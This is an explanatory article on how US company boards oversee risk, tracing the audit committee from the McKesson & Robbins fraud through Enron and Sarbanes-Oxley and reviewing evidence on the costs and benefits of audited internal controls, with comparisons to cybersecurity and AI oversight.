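# How Company Boards Oversee AI, Compared with Cybersecurity and Audit

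## What a board is and how it oversees a risk

Board oversight of artificial intelligence is how a company's directors make sure its managers identify, control and report the risks of the AI the company builds or uses. In the United States, it is the newest of three comparable duties. Directors oversee financial reporting through an audit committee, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made compulsory for companies listed on a stock exchange. They oversee cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems and data against intrusion, through committees that most large companies now name in public filings. AI oversight is mostly voluntary, and practice varies a good deal between companies.

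A board of directors is a group of people whom the shareholders elect to direct a company on their behalf. The same board oversees AI, cybersecurity and audit. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and answers to the shareholders for the result. Managers run the business and manage its risks, and the board's task is to see that they do both properly.

### Directors and their independence

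The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) compiles figures on the boards of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies. The average board has 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 are independent, meaning that they have no job at the company and no material business tie to it. On 65% of boards, the chief executive is the only non-independent director. Of the independent directors, 31% are current or former chief executives and 28% come from finance. Current or former chief executives made up 37% of new directors in Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), up from 30% a year earlier.

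The stock exchanges define independence. NYSE (2026), the rulebook of the New York Stock Exchange, requires a majority of independent directors. The board judges whether each one qualifies, and must find that the director has no material relationship with the company. Whatever the board thinks, a director is not independent if they worked for the company in the last three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, excluding directors' fees and pension. A director is also disqualified if their current employer does business with the company worth more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. A large shareholding does not in itself disqualify a director, because the exchange's concern is independence from management.

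Independent directors have less reason than insiders to protect the chief executive, but they also know less about the company and have little time to learn. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and about a third met five times or fewer, according to Spencer Stuart. The average independent director sits on 2.1 public company boards. Directors therefore learn about the company largely from papers and presentations that its managers prepare. A manager who leaves something out, whether from tact, optimism or dishonesty, can keep a board ignorant of it for a long time. Most of the safeguards that boards have built around financial reporting exist to deal with this problem.

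### Committees and charters

A board that meets seven times a year cannot go through the accounts line by line, so it gives detailed work to committees of its members, which report back to the full board. NYSE requires three: an audit committee, a compensation committee for executives' pay, and a nominating committee, which picks candidates for the board and maintains the board's rules. Only independent directors may sit on them. The board adopts a written charter for each committee that sets out its responsibilities, and the company must post each charter on its website.

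A company in which one owner holds more than half the votes does not need an independent majority on its board, or independent pay and nominating committees. It must still have an independent audit committee.

Boards can add committees beyond the required three. Spencer Stuart found that 71% of S&P 500 boards have more than three standing committees. Across the index, 18% of boards have a science and technology committee, twice the share in 2015, and 11% have a risk committee, mostly at financial companies. Smaller companies often have only the minimum. Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones report in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a much broader index, had three committees or fewer in 2025.

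When no committee exists for a new kind of risk, it often goes to the audit committee. NYSE requires that committee to discuss the company's "policies with respect to risk assessment and risk management", but adds that assessing and managing risk is the job of the chief executive and senior management. The law firm WilmerHale has called the exchange's commentary on this duty somewhat ambiguous, since other bodies may handle risk but the audit committee should still review their processes in a general way. Tonello and colleagues note that outside finance, the audit committee typically oversees risk. Directors whom the board chose for their knowledge of accounts can therefore end up overseeing risks related to hacking, factory safety or software.

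Charters also need careful reading because companies with little else in common may take the same sentence about risk from a template. Law firms publish model charters, as Wachtell Lipton does in its guide for audit committees, and advise each company to adapt them to its own circumstances.

### Proxy statements and annual reports as evidence

Outsiders cannot attend board meetings, and companies do not publish the minutes, so most of what researchers know about boards comes from two documents. The proxy statement goes to shareholders before the annual meeting and describes the directors, their pay and the committees. A company listed in New York also reports there which directors its board has judged independent, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's handbook. The Form 10-K is the annual report that a public company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal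 regulator of the stock market. It contains the audited accounts and describes the company's main risks.

Researchers can count statements in these documents across hundreds of companies with little effort, but the counts measure disclosure, which can change even when practice doesn't. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies that reported their directors' race or ethnicity fell from 98% to 66%, after a court struck down a Nasdaq disclosure rule. Among the companies that still reported, Tonello and colleagues found the share of non-White directors almost unchanged, at 24.7% compared with 25.7%, though they warn that these companies may not be typical.

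Filings can also make boards look less active than they are. Only 27% of S&P 500 boards report using an outside firm to evaluate their performance, and Spencer Stuart thinks the true figure may be higher.

Companies are more likely to overstate their directors' skills than to understate them. Tonello and colleagues report that the share of S&P 500 directors whose companies credit them with technology expertise rose from 20% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. New directors can hardly account for all of that increase. Spencer Stuart's figures show that about 7% of seats turned over in 2025, and four years at that rate would replace fewer than a third of directors. Only 16% of the new directors in 2025 had a background in technology or telecommunications. Over roughly the same period, the share of boards publishing a table of directors' skills rose from 38% to 80%. Much of the increase in reported technology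 expertise therefore probably comes from companies describing the skills of directors they already had. This matters for AI because much of the evidence consists of such descriptions.

The filings may soon change. In May 2026 the SEC issued proposals that would alter how often companies report and what they must disclose, according to Gibson Dunn's *Key Current Securities and Governance Issues for Boards of Directors* (2026). The SEC (2026) has since proposed to reform the proxy process and rescind its rule on shareholder proposals, the resolutions that investors place in a company's proxy statement. In November it proposed changes to the disclosure of executive and director pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing pay rules.

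### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual way to classify the groups of employees between a director and the company's daily work. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. The first line consists of the managers and staff who run the business and operate its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, fraud and failures. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as compliance, risk or information security, who write policies, monitor how well colleagues follow them and challenge decisions. The third line is internal audit, a team that tests whether the controls work and has no part in running them.

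The board sits above the lines. The IIA acknowledges that the board would logically count as a line too, but leaves it unnumbered to avoid confusion. The external auditor, an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on the accounts, sits beside the lines and provides external assurance.

The groups differ in how independent they are of the people whose work they judge. Risk and compliance specialists are part of management, and the IIA considers them "never fully independent" of it, even if their head reports directly to the board. Internal audit answers to the board, which appoints and dismisses its head, approves its work plan and meets its head in private. If internal audit has recently run an activity itself, a qualified outsider has to check that activity independently.

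*The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by Protecht, a company that sells risk software, traces "three lines of defence" to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already worked this way. The auditors' association adopted the phrase in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. On July 8, 2026, it replaced its 2020 version with a new statement. IIA's *Statements of Position* lists boards as the new statement's primary audience. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that the statement keeps the core structure and has more on coordination and independence.

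The Three Lines Model is voluntary. *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the Society for Corporate Governance, whose members advise boards, urged the auditors to keep the model conceptual and avoid anything in the draft of the new statement that readers could take as prescriptive. Protecht worries that internal auditors may end up reviewing their own advice despite safeguards on paper, because a companion statement lets them take part in a broad range of risk work that second-line specialists already do. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, however, must have one part of the model, an internal audit function, though they may hire any outside firm except their external auditor to provide it.

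### How a wrong number reaches the committee

Suppose a clerk at a machinery maker records a $4 million sale on December 30, but the machines don't leave the warehouse until January 6. Under the company's accounting policy, the sale belongs to the new year, so the old year's revenue is $4 million too high.

The clerk's own department has the first chance to catch the error. A common control is to match every invoice against a shipping record before the books close. A supervisor who does this finds no shipment and reverses the entry. No director hears of it, which is the right outcome for almost all errors.

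If the supervisor skips the check, the finance specialists who wrote the revenue policy may wonder why sales jumped in the last two days of the year. Internal audit may find the sale when it tests a sample of December invoices, and would then report both the wrong entry and the skipped check. The external auditor may pick the same invoice for its own sample when it audits the annual accounts, and propose a correction.

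Management can accept the correction or dispute it. If the company has revenue of $2 billion, the error is 0.2% of revenue, and the auditor may agree that it is too small to mislead an investor and can be left uncorrected. Accountants call this a "passed" adjustment. NYSE suggests that the audit committee ask about passed adjustments, and requires it to regularly review any significant disagreement between the auditor and management and any limits that management put on the auditor's work. The committee must also discuss the annual and quarterly accounts with management and the auditor, and report regularly to the full board.

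The committee ought to focus on how the $4 million error happened rather than on its size. If nobody matched invoices to shipments in December, other sales may be wrong as well, and next year's error could be ten times larger. Directors who hear only the amount will reasonably conclude that the matter is trivial, so someone needs to tell them which control failed and how many transactions depended on it.

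Now suppose the clerk made the early entry on orders from the head of sales, who wanted to reach a bonus target. Every report that goes up through management may now pass through someone with a reason to soften it. The rules for listed companies provide ways for information to bypass such people. The audit committee must meet separately with the internal auditors and with the external auditor, and NYSE observes that separate sessions may bring out more than joint ones. An SEC rule also requires the committee to set up a channel through which employees, including the clerk, can raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously.

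### Five questions for comparing audit, cybersecurity and AI

The wrong number had a fairly clear path to the board because people had set one up in advance. Five questions help show how much of a similar path exists for a hacked database or a faulty AI system.

- *Who is responsible?* A named committee with the duty in its charter is a stronger answer than a sentence saying that the whole board takes an interest. For the accounts, the exchange's rules settle the matter: the audit committee may not pass its required duties to another committee.

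- *Who is competent?* Every member of a New York-listed company's audit committee must be able to read financial statements, or learn to within a reasonable time, and at least one must have accounting or financial management expertise. The board itself decides who qualifies. No comparable exchange rule covers AI, but companies increasingly advertise what they have: EY (2026) found that in 2022 only 11% of S&P 500 companies named a director with AI experience in their proxy statements, and that by 2026 the share had risen to 37%. Counting experts may be the wrong test, however. Spencer Stuart suggests that a director who has led a digital transformation can be more use to a company facing disruption from AI than a technical specialist.

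- *What information reaches the board, and how often?* S&P 500 audit committees met 8.1 times on average in 2025, and the quarterly accounts give them a fixed timetable and figures that they can set beside last year's. A yearly slide presentation on a subject with no agreed measures is much weaker, even if a company could describe both in its proxy statement as regular reporting.

- *Who checks it independently?* The answer may be nobody, or internal audit, or an outside firm that examines the evidence and signs an opinion. It also matters who chooses the checker and whether the checker can speak to directors without managers in the room.

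- *What happens after a failure?* A company that finds a serious error in its published accounts has to correct them in public. Regulators may then investigate, and shareholders may sue the directors, though they seldom win. Other failures can stay inside the company unless some rule forces them out, and then neither investors nor other boards learn from them.

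## How the audit committee became compulsory, 1939 to 2003

The audit committee began as advice after a fraud in the 1930s. Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002, nearly 62 years after the SEC first recommended it. Between those dates, the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange tightened the advice in stages, usually because a scandal had embarrassed boards with a weak audit committee or none.

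### The McKesson and Robbins fraud

The drug company McKesson & Robbins reported assets of more than $87 million in its 1937 accounts, but about $19 million of those assets did not exist. The SEC published its findings in December 1940, and the summary in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) divides the $19 million into $10 million of imaginary inventory, $9 million supposedly owed by customers, and $75,000 in the bank. By the time the fraud came to light in December 1938, the false assets had grown to about $21 million.

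The company's president, Frank Donald Coster, ran the scheme. His real name was Philip Musica, and he had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. One was the assistant treasurer, one ran the shipping and warehouse department in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and one managed dummy firms from outside the company. On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored the goods for it. A sales agent then sold them to foreign customers, and a banking house in Montreal handled the payments. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all fictitious or fronts for Coster. About $24.8 million of real cash left the company over the years, and all but $2.9 million came back disguised as customers' payments, so the accounts showed that every customer had paid.

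The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Coster's businesses for 14 years and spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, according to the American Institute of Accountants' summary of the testimony for its members (1939). The letters they obtained from the Canadian suppliers to confirm the inventory were forged, and they did not inspect the goods. When they suggested writing to the customers to confirm the debts, Coster asked them not to, and they agreed it was unnecessary.

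The directors were in no position to notice. Coster, who was committing the fraud, limited the auditors' checks. He or his controller appointed them by letter each year, and they addressed their detailed report to him. The SEC found that, with rare exceptions, board members had no part in arranging the audit and did not know what the engagement letter or the report contained.

The SEC proposed that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditors and arrange the details of their work, and that shareholders elect the auditors. Auditors would send their reports to every director and answer questions at the shareholders' meeting. Price, Waterhouse objected that no practical system could stop a conspiracy led by a chief executive, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. The SEC replied that alert auditors should catch gross overstatements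 whatever their cause. But it doubted that checking more paperwork would have helped at McKesson, since the same staff would only have looked at more forgeries.

The SEC also considered writing its own detailed auditing rules but decided against it. Accountants had already agreed to inspect inventories and confirm debts with customers as normal practice, and the SEC preferred to leave the profession in charge "until experience should prove the contrary", an arrangement that lasted until 2002.

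The New York Stock Exchange had started its own inquiry, which produced the *Report of Sub-Committee on Independent Audits and Audit Procedure* (1939) that August. Historians often trace the exchange's support for audit committees to this report, but Hills (1976), a later chairman of the SEC, dated the exchange's first recommendation to 1940.

### From advice to a listing requirement

Few companies took the advice at first. General Motors had an audit committee from 1939, and some banks and insurers had older ones, but a 1970 study still found that their use "was not general". *Audit Committees* (Loomis, 1978), a history by a serving SEC commissioner, cites figures for nearly 900 companies from the Conference Board, a business research group. The share with an audit committee rose from 24% in 1967 to 45% in 1972 and 90% in 1977.

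Official encouragement explains part of that rise. In 1972 the SEC endorsed audit committees of outside directors for every public company. A year later the exchange called them "a necessity" and strongly recommended them. From 1974 companies had to disclose whether they had one.

A bribery scandal then turned the recommendation into a rule. In the mid-1970s many large companies admitted to "questionable payments", often bribes to foreign officials, which their managers had hidden from auditors and directors with misleading records. In May 1976 Hills wrote to the exchange's new head, William Batten, and suggested making audit committees a condition of listing. Hills argued that this would achieve the aim "without increasing direct government regulation". In *Listed Companies*, a memo to the exchange's directors, Morris (1976) wrote that the SEC's recent cases on improper payments had apparently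 prompted the letter.

Hills drew evidence from those cases. Some of the companies had no audit committee, and at all but one of the others, the committee had existed for only part of the period or had not been wholly independent of management. This pattern suggests that a good committee reduces the risk of bribery, but all of these companies had been paying bribes. Hills did not report how many companies with weak committees, or none, had not paid bribes, so the cases cannot show how much a good committee reduces the risk.

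Hills had guessed that perhaps two-thirds of listed companies had independent audit committees. That summer the exchange telephoned a random sample of 150 listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange's *Independent Audit Committees* (1976) reports that 81 of them, or 54%, had an audit committee with at least three outside directors. Another 35 had a committee of some other kind, in many cases with a manager or the company's lawyer on it, and 34 had none. Independent committees were more common at companies with many shareholders than at those with few.

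In 1977 the exchange required every American company with common stock listed there to have an audit committee by June 30, 1978, made up solely of directors "independent of management". The definition of independence was loose. A company's former officers could sit on the committee if the board considered them independent, even though the exchange had refused to count retired officers as outside directors in its survey.

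A stronger rule could also have come from the accountants' professional body or from Congress. The professional body considered telling its members to refuse an opinion to any client without an audit committee, but the idea was poorly received at a public hearing, and Loomis expected it to fail. Congress had the power to require committees but did not use it. In December 1977 it passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which required almost all publicly owned companies to maintain internal accounting controls. American companies were therefore legally required to have controls a quarter of a century before they were required to have a committee overseeing them. Loomis supported audit committees but warned against creating one unless the board and management were willing to give it a job to do, since it would otherwise be "a facade which may be misleading".

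### The Blue Ribbon Committee of 1999

Twenty years later, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt thought many committees were close to that description. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he complained that some committees met only a few times a year, gave the accounts a perfunctory review, and included members who were unqualified or too close to management. His larger concern was "earnings management", in which companies bend accounting judgments so that their profits match investors' expectations.

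The exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran the Nasdaq market, sponsored the Blue Ribbon Committee, an eleven-member panel of regulators, accountants and executives. The panel formed in September 1998 and reported on February 8, 1999, according to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999). Its ten recommendations mainly concerned audit committee members' independence and qualifications, their duties, and their dealings with the external auditor.

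Most of this became binding within a year. The exchange's new rule, which the SEC published in December 1999, introduced the tests of financial literacy and expertise that still apply. It also barred former employees from the committee until three years after they left, which closed much of the gap in the 1977 policy. The SEC added its own disclosure rules. The changes, described in FindLaw's *Recent Changes to SEC Rules and Listing Requirements*, also required companies to have an outside auditor review their quarterly accounts before filing them. Previously, a company could publish three quarters of figures before an outside auditor reviewed any of them.

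Lipton (1999), a lawyer who advised many boards, asked in *Recommendations of the Blue Ribbon Committee* whether the proposals confused the roles of directors, managers and auditors. If a committee of part-time directors has to vouch for the quality of the accounts, the auditors may feel less responsible for it. Lipton also thought the definition of independence might be too restrictive. The rules went ahead, and within two years a company collapsed despite having a qualified audit committee.

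### What Enron's audit committee knew

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its audit committee had an unusually well-qualified chair, Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called him as a witness in May 2002.

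In February 1999 partners of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the audit committee that some of the company's accounting methods were high risk, meaning that regulators or other accountants might well reject them. The directors did not ask for a second opinion. They also knew that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron, because the board had set aside its code of conduct to allow it. The board relied on the audit committee to review those deals once a year, but the reviews were brief.

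Other facts never reached the committee, or reached it too late. Fastow was making tens of millions of dollars from the partnerships, and the directors did not find out how much until October 2001. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, but Andersen did not mention this when it met the audit committee a week later. Andersen had reasons to keep Enron happy, since Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, warning that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Weeks passed before other directors heard of the letter.

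The directors maintained that managers and auditors had misled them. The subcommittee's report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), rejected that as a full defence and concluded that the board "knowingly allowed Enron to engage in high risk accounting practices" (quoted in IAS Plus, 2002). Both accounts are partly right. The directors lacked facts that would have alarmed almost anyone, but they had been told enough that they should have asked harder questions.

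At McKesson, Coster's directors had no contact with the auditors, so a committee that met them would have been a real change. Enron's directors met their auditors regularly, but the auditors held back. A remedy therefore had to address the auditors' incentives as well as the committee's.

### Section 301 and the committee's powers

In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Its internal auditors had found the entries and taken them to the audit committee over the objections of the finance chief. Congress had been arguing about reform since Enron's collapse, and within weeks of WorldCom's disclosure it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on July 30.

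In Section 301 of the Act, Congress told the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee falls short of certain standards. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3. A listed company that falls short gets a chance to fix the problem before it loses its listing. The rule doesn't apply to public companies with no listed shares or other securities. Most listed American companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31, 2004, whichever came first. Small and foreign companies had until July 2005.

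The committee's central power is to appoint the external auditor, set its pay, oversee its work and dismiss it if necessary. It also settles disagreements between the auditor and management. The SEC explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that an auditor who sees management as its employer may have little incentive to raise concerns. Shareholders can still vote on the choice of auditor, as the SEC had proposed in 1940, but the committee makes the recommendation.

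The independence test is stricter than the exchange's test for other directors. A member of the audit committee may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company, however small, apart from directors' pay. Companies and their advisers asked for an exception for trivial amounts. Investor groups opposed it, and the SEC refused because Congress had written the word "any" into the Act. The ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or investment bank where the member is a partner. A member also may not control the company or belong to its controlling group. A director who is not an executive and holds no more than 10% of the voting shares is treated as not controlling the company. A larger holding does not automatically disqualify a director, but the company has to decide from the facts whether the director has control.

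The committee must also set up the confidential complaints channel that the clerk at the machinery maker could use. The SEC reasoned that managers may lack the incentive to report their own questionable practices, and that employees may fear reprisals if they report through managers. It let each committee design its own channel, although some investors and some firms that sold hotline services wanted a uniform system.

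Lastly, the committee can hire its own lawyers and accountants, and the company must pay whatever the committee considers appropriate. The committee can therefore investigate a finance chief it suspects without asking that person to approve the budget. The SEC asked whether to cap this spending, and the overwhelming majority of those who answered opposed a cap.

The SEC also asked whether the committee should appoint and oversee the head of internal audit. Most who answered that question opposed a federal requirement, and the SEC left it out. The New York Stock Exchange's own rules went further than the Act. They required at least three members on the committee, according to CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized*. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* dates the exchange's proposal for a compulsory internal audit function to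 October 2003.

### Sections 302, 404 and 407

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated them. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about every significant deficiency in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls.

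Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year and publish its conclusion. Suppose the machinery maker's staff stopped matching invoices to shipping records in December. Even if every sale was recorded correctly, management would have to assess whether a large error could have occurred without another control catching it in time. If so, the company has a "material weakness" and must report that its controls are not effective. Investors can therefore learn of a faulty control before it leads to an error in the accounts.

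Section 404(b) requires the external auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion on them. In practice, the auditor must test a sample of the controls rather than only read management's report. Companies have complained more about the cost of this provision than of any other in the Act, and Congress later exempted many smaller companies.

Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. The SEC's rules also require the company to name the expert and state whether that person is independent. The Act does not require companies to appoint an expert, relying instead on the embarrassment of publicly admitting that they have none. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange are also subject to the exchange's own rule on expertise.

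### The auditors' regulator

Sarbanes-Oxley ended the arrangement the SEC had chosen in 1940. Until 2002, American accountants wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its funding comes from fees on public companies and brokers, so the accounting firms do not control its money.

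Any firm that audits a company registered with the SEC must register with the PCAOB, which sets the standards for these audits. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 such companies every year, and most smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. If they decide that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, they record a deficiency, though the accounts may still be correct. The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals, and bar them from auditing public companies.

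*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better inspection results for the six largest firms in August, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms inspected in 2025. Both rely on the regulator's own findings. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so deficiency rates do not describe the average audit. The rates can also change when inspectors change how they choose or grade files.

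The PCAOB is also changing. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections and the new standard on firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In November it moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, which O'Bannon (2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*) calls the largest mass revocation in its history. The same month it created five enforcement units, including one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

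The PCAOB has no authority over directors, but it affects them through the auditor, which must tell the audit committee about matters such as significant risks, difficulties during the audit, uncorrected errors and disagreements with management. In 1999 an Andersen partner could choose how bluntly to describe Enron's accounting, but partners now have to cover a written list of matters with the committee, and an inspector may later check the file.

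### One year of an audit committee's work

For a large company whose financial year ends in December, the cycle starts in spring. The committee decides whether to keep the auditor, agrees its fee and approves any other work it will do for the company. Shareholders usually vote on the choice of auditor at the annual meeting. In late April or early May, the committee goes through the first-quarter accounts with management and the auditor before the company files them.

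Over the summer the auditor presents its plan to the committee: which parts of the business it will visit, which accounts it considers most likely to be wrong, and how large an error has to be before it matters. The committee can push for more work in an area that worries it. At McKesson, Coster alone discussed the plan with the auditors. The committee also reviews the second-quarter accounts and internal audit's findings so far.

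In the autumn, management and the auditors test controls. If a control fails in September, the company has time to fix and retest it before December 31, the date on which management must judge whether the controls work. The third-quarter accounts arrive in October or November. Around then the committee typically reviews complaints from employees and approves the next year's internal audit plan.

The committee is busiest in January and February. It discusses the annual results before the company announces them, then hears the auditor's conclusions, including any errors that management declined to correct. It also considers the auditor's two proposed opinions, one on the accounts and one on the controls. If satisfied, it recommends that the board include the audited accounts in the Form 10-K, which the largest companies must file within 60 days of the year's end. A short committee report, with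 the members' names below it, then appears in the proxy statement.

The company that Coster once led survives as McKesson, a drug distributor. Its present charter requires the audit committee to meet separately with the internal and external auditors throughout the year, keep written minutes, and report to the board at least every quarter. The quarterly timing depends on the SEC's reporting rules, which may change under its May 2026 proposals.

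### The five questions applied to audit

The audit committee is responsible for overseeing the accounts and the auditor, while management remains responsible for preparing the accounts. A company cannot avoid the duty of oversight by not forming a committee, because under Sarbanes-Oxley the whole board then counts as the audit committee. At a listed company, every director would then have to pass the independence test.

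The rules set a minimum level of expertise for audit committee members, but the board judges whether its members meet it. Enron is a poor argument for adding more accountants. Jaedicke would have passed any test of expertise, and Enron's committee had the knowledge to see the danger but did not pursue it.

The audit committee receives audited or reviewed figures every quarter, along with the officers' certificates and what the auditors tell it in private. It still depends on other people's candour. The SEC acknowledged in 2003 that the committee "must place some reliance on management for information".

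Internal audit tests the company's controls. The external auditor gives an opinion on the accounts and, at larger companies, on the controls, and the PCAOB inspects the external auditor. The company still pays its external auditor, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the decision about that payment from executives to independent directors.

A company that finds its published accounts unreliable must generally announce it within four business days. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if the company has to correct the accounts because of misconduct, the chief executive and the finance chief may have to repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the faulty accounts were first published. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false signing was wilful. The Act created no matching penalty for audit committee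 members who miss the problem.

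## What audited internal controls cost and achieved, 2004 to 2026

Since 2004, section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required larger American companies to obtain an auditor's opinion on their internal controls every year. The cost of that opinion is now fairly clear, but its benefit is harder to measure because the companies that must obtain it are also bigger and better staffed than those that are exempt.

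### What counts as a material weakness

A material weakness is a flaw in the controls, or a combination of flaws, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will get into the accounts and the company won't catch it in time. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Management cannot call the controls effective if they have even one material weakness. A less serious flaw that still deserves the audit committee's attention is called a "significant deficiency", and the company does not have to publish it.

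A company that repairs a weakness before the year-end assessment can still report effective controls, so the published figures understate how often controls fail.

Whether a company needs the auditor's opinion depends mainly on its public float, the market value of the shares outside investors hold. The table gives figures from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies. A restatement is a correction of accounts a company has already published.

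| Group | Public float | Auditor's opinion on controls | Ineffective controls, average 2021–2024 | Ineffective four years running, to 2024 | Material restatements, average 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $700 million or more | Required | 5.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Mid-sized | $75 million to $700 million, with revenue of at least $100 million | Required | 15.7% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Small | Under $75 million, or under $700 million with revenue below $100 million | Not required | 41.8% | 24.9% | 5.4% |

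Most newly public companies with revenue below $1.235 billion are also exempt for up to five years, and the restatement column leaves them out.

Of the small companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, 69% had also done so in each of the three previous years, so publishing a weakness evidently does not force a company to fix it. Small companies have fewer people to divide duties among, which must explain part of the gap between the groups. The lack of an outside check may explain some of the rest.

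Small and mid-sized companies restate their accounts at similar rates, even though their controls differ greatly. The SEC notes that many small companies have little or no revenue, and such companies tend to restate less. The rates also include only detected errors, and a company with weak controls and no control audit may detect fewer.

### Comparing companies on either side of the threshold

The $75 million threshold gives economists a natural experiment for separating the effect of section 404 from that of company size. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, but in 2004 only the larger one had to comply. If their audit fees or accounts then diverge, the rule is the most likely cause.

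*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used that line to compare American companies and a second line, at $700 million, to compare foreign companies, which could delay the auditor's opinion if they fell below it. It found that audit costs rose significantly at small companies that had to comply. These companies also reported earnings more conservatively, meaning they were slower to book doubtful profits. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms. Because American companies below their line could put off all of section 404, the American comparison includes the cost of management's own assessment as well as the auditor's opinion.

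Share prices also moved when the SEC postponed the rule. According to the SEC's proposal, *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002* (Zhang, 2007) found that small companies given a longer delay gained 1.3% in value compared with those given a shorter one. That is about $290,000 for the median small company in the full sample, which was worth $22 million. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, the length of the delay made no significant difference.

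The method works only if companies do not choose their side of the line, and some did. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2022) found an unusual number of companies with floats just below $75 million between 2003 and 2009, and almost no clustering there from 2010 to 2015. A company that keeps its float below the line to avoid an audit may expect unusually high costs or have something to hide, so it is not a good comparison for companies just above it. Iliev's results come from the years when this clustering was common.

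Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated how much the exemption saved small companies and what it cost. They compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014, according to a summary by freewritings.law (2018). Companies worth less than $300 million that needed the auditor's opinion paid an average of $73,165 more a year because of it. Exempt companies together saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014.

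Ge and colleagues compare that saving with two costs of weaknesses that exempt companies failed to report. Companies that left such weaknesses unrepaired lost $719 million in operating performance. Investors also learned late about problems that would have cut the companies' market value by $935 million. The second figure is at least partly a transfer from people who bought the overpriced shares to people who sold them, rather than a loss to society. The $719 million alone exceeds the saving. However, both figures depend on an estimate of how many weaknesses companies did not disclose, because nobody can count these directly.

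Newer evidence points the other way. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million from obtaining an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, including many that had been paying for one for years. Most stopped obtaining it. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and colleagues, 2024) compared them with companies that still had to comply. According to the SEC, the study found no significant difference in the weaknesses that management disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. Good habits from the audited years may take time to fade, and low-revenue companies often have simple accounts. Even so, this is the most relevant evidence on what happens when a company stops having its controls audited.

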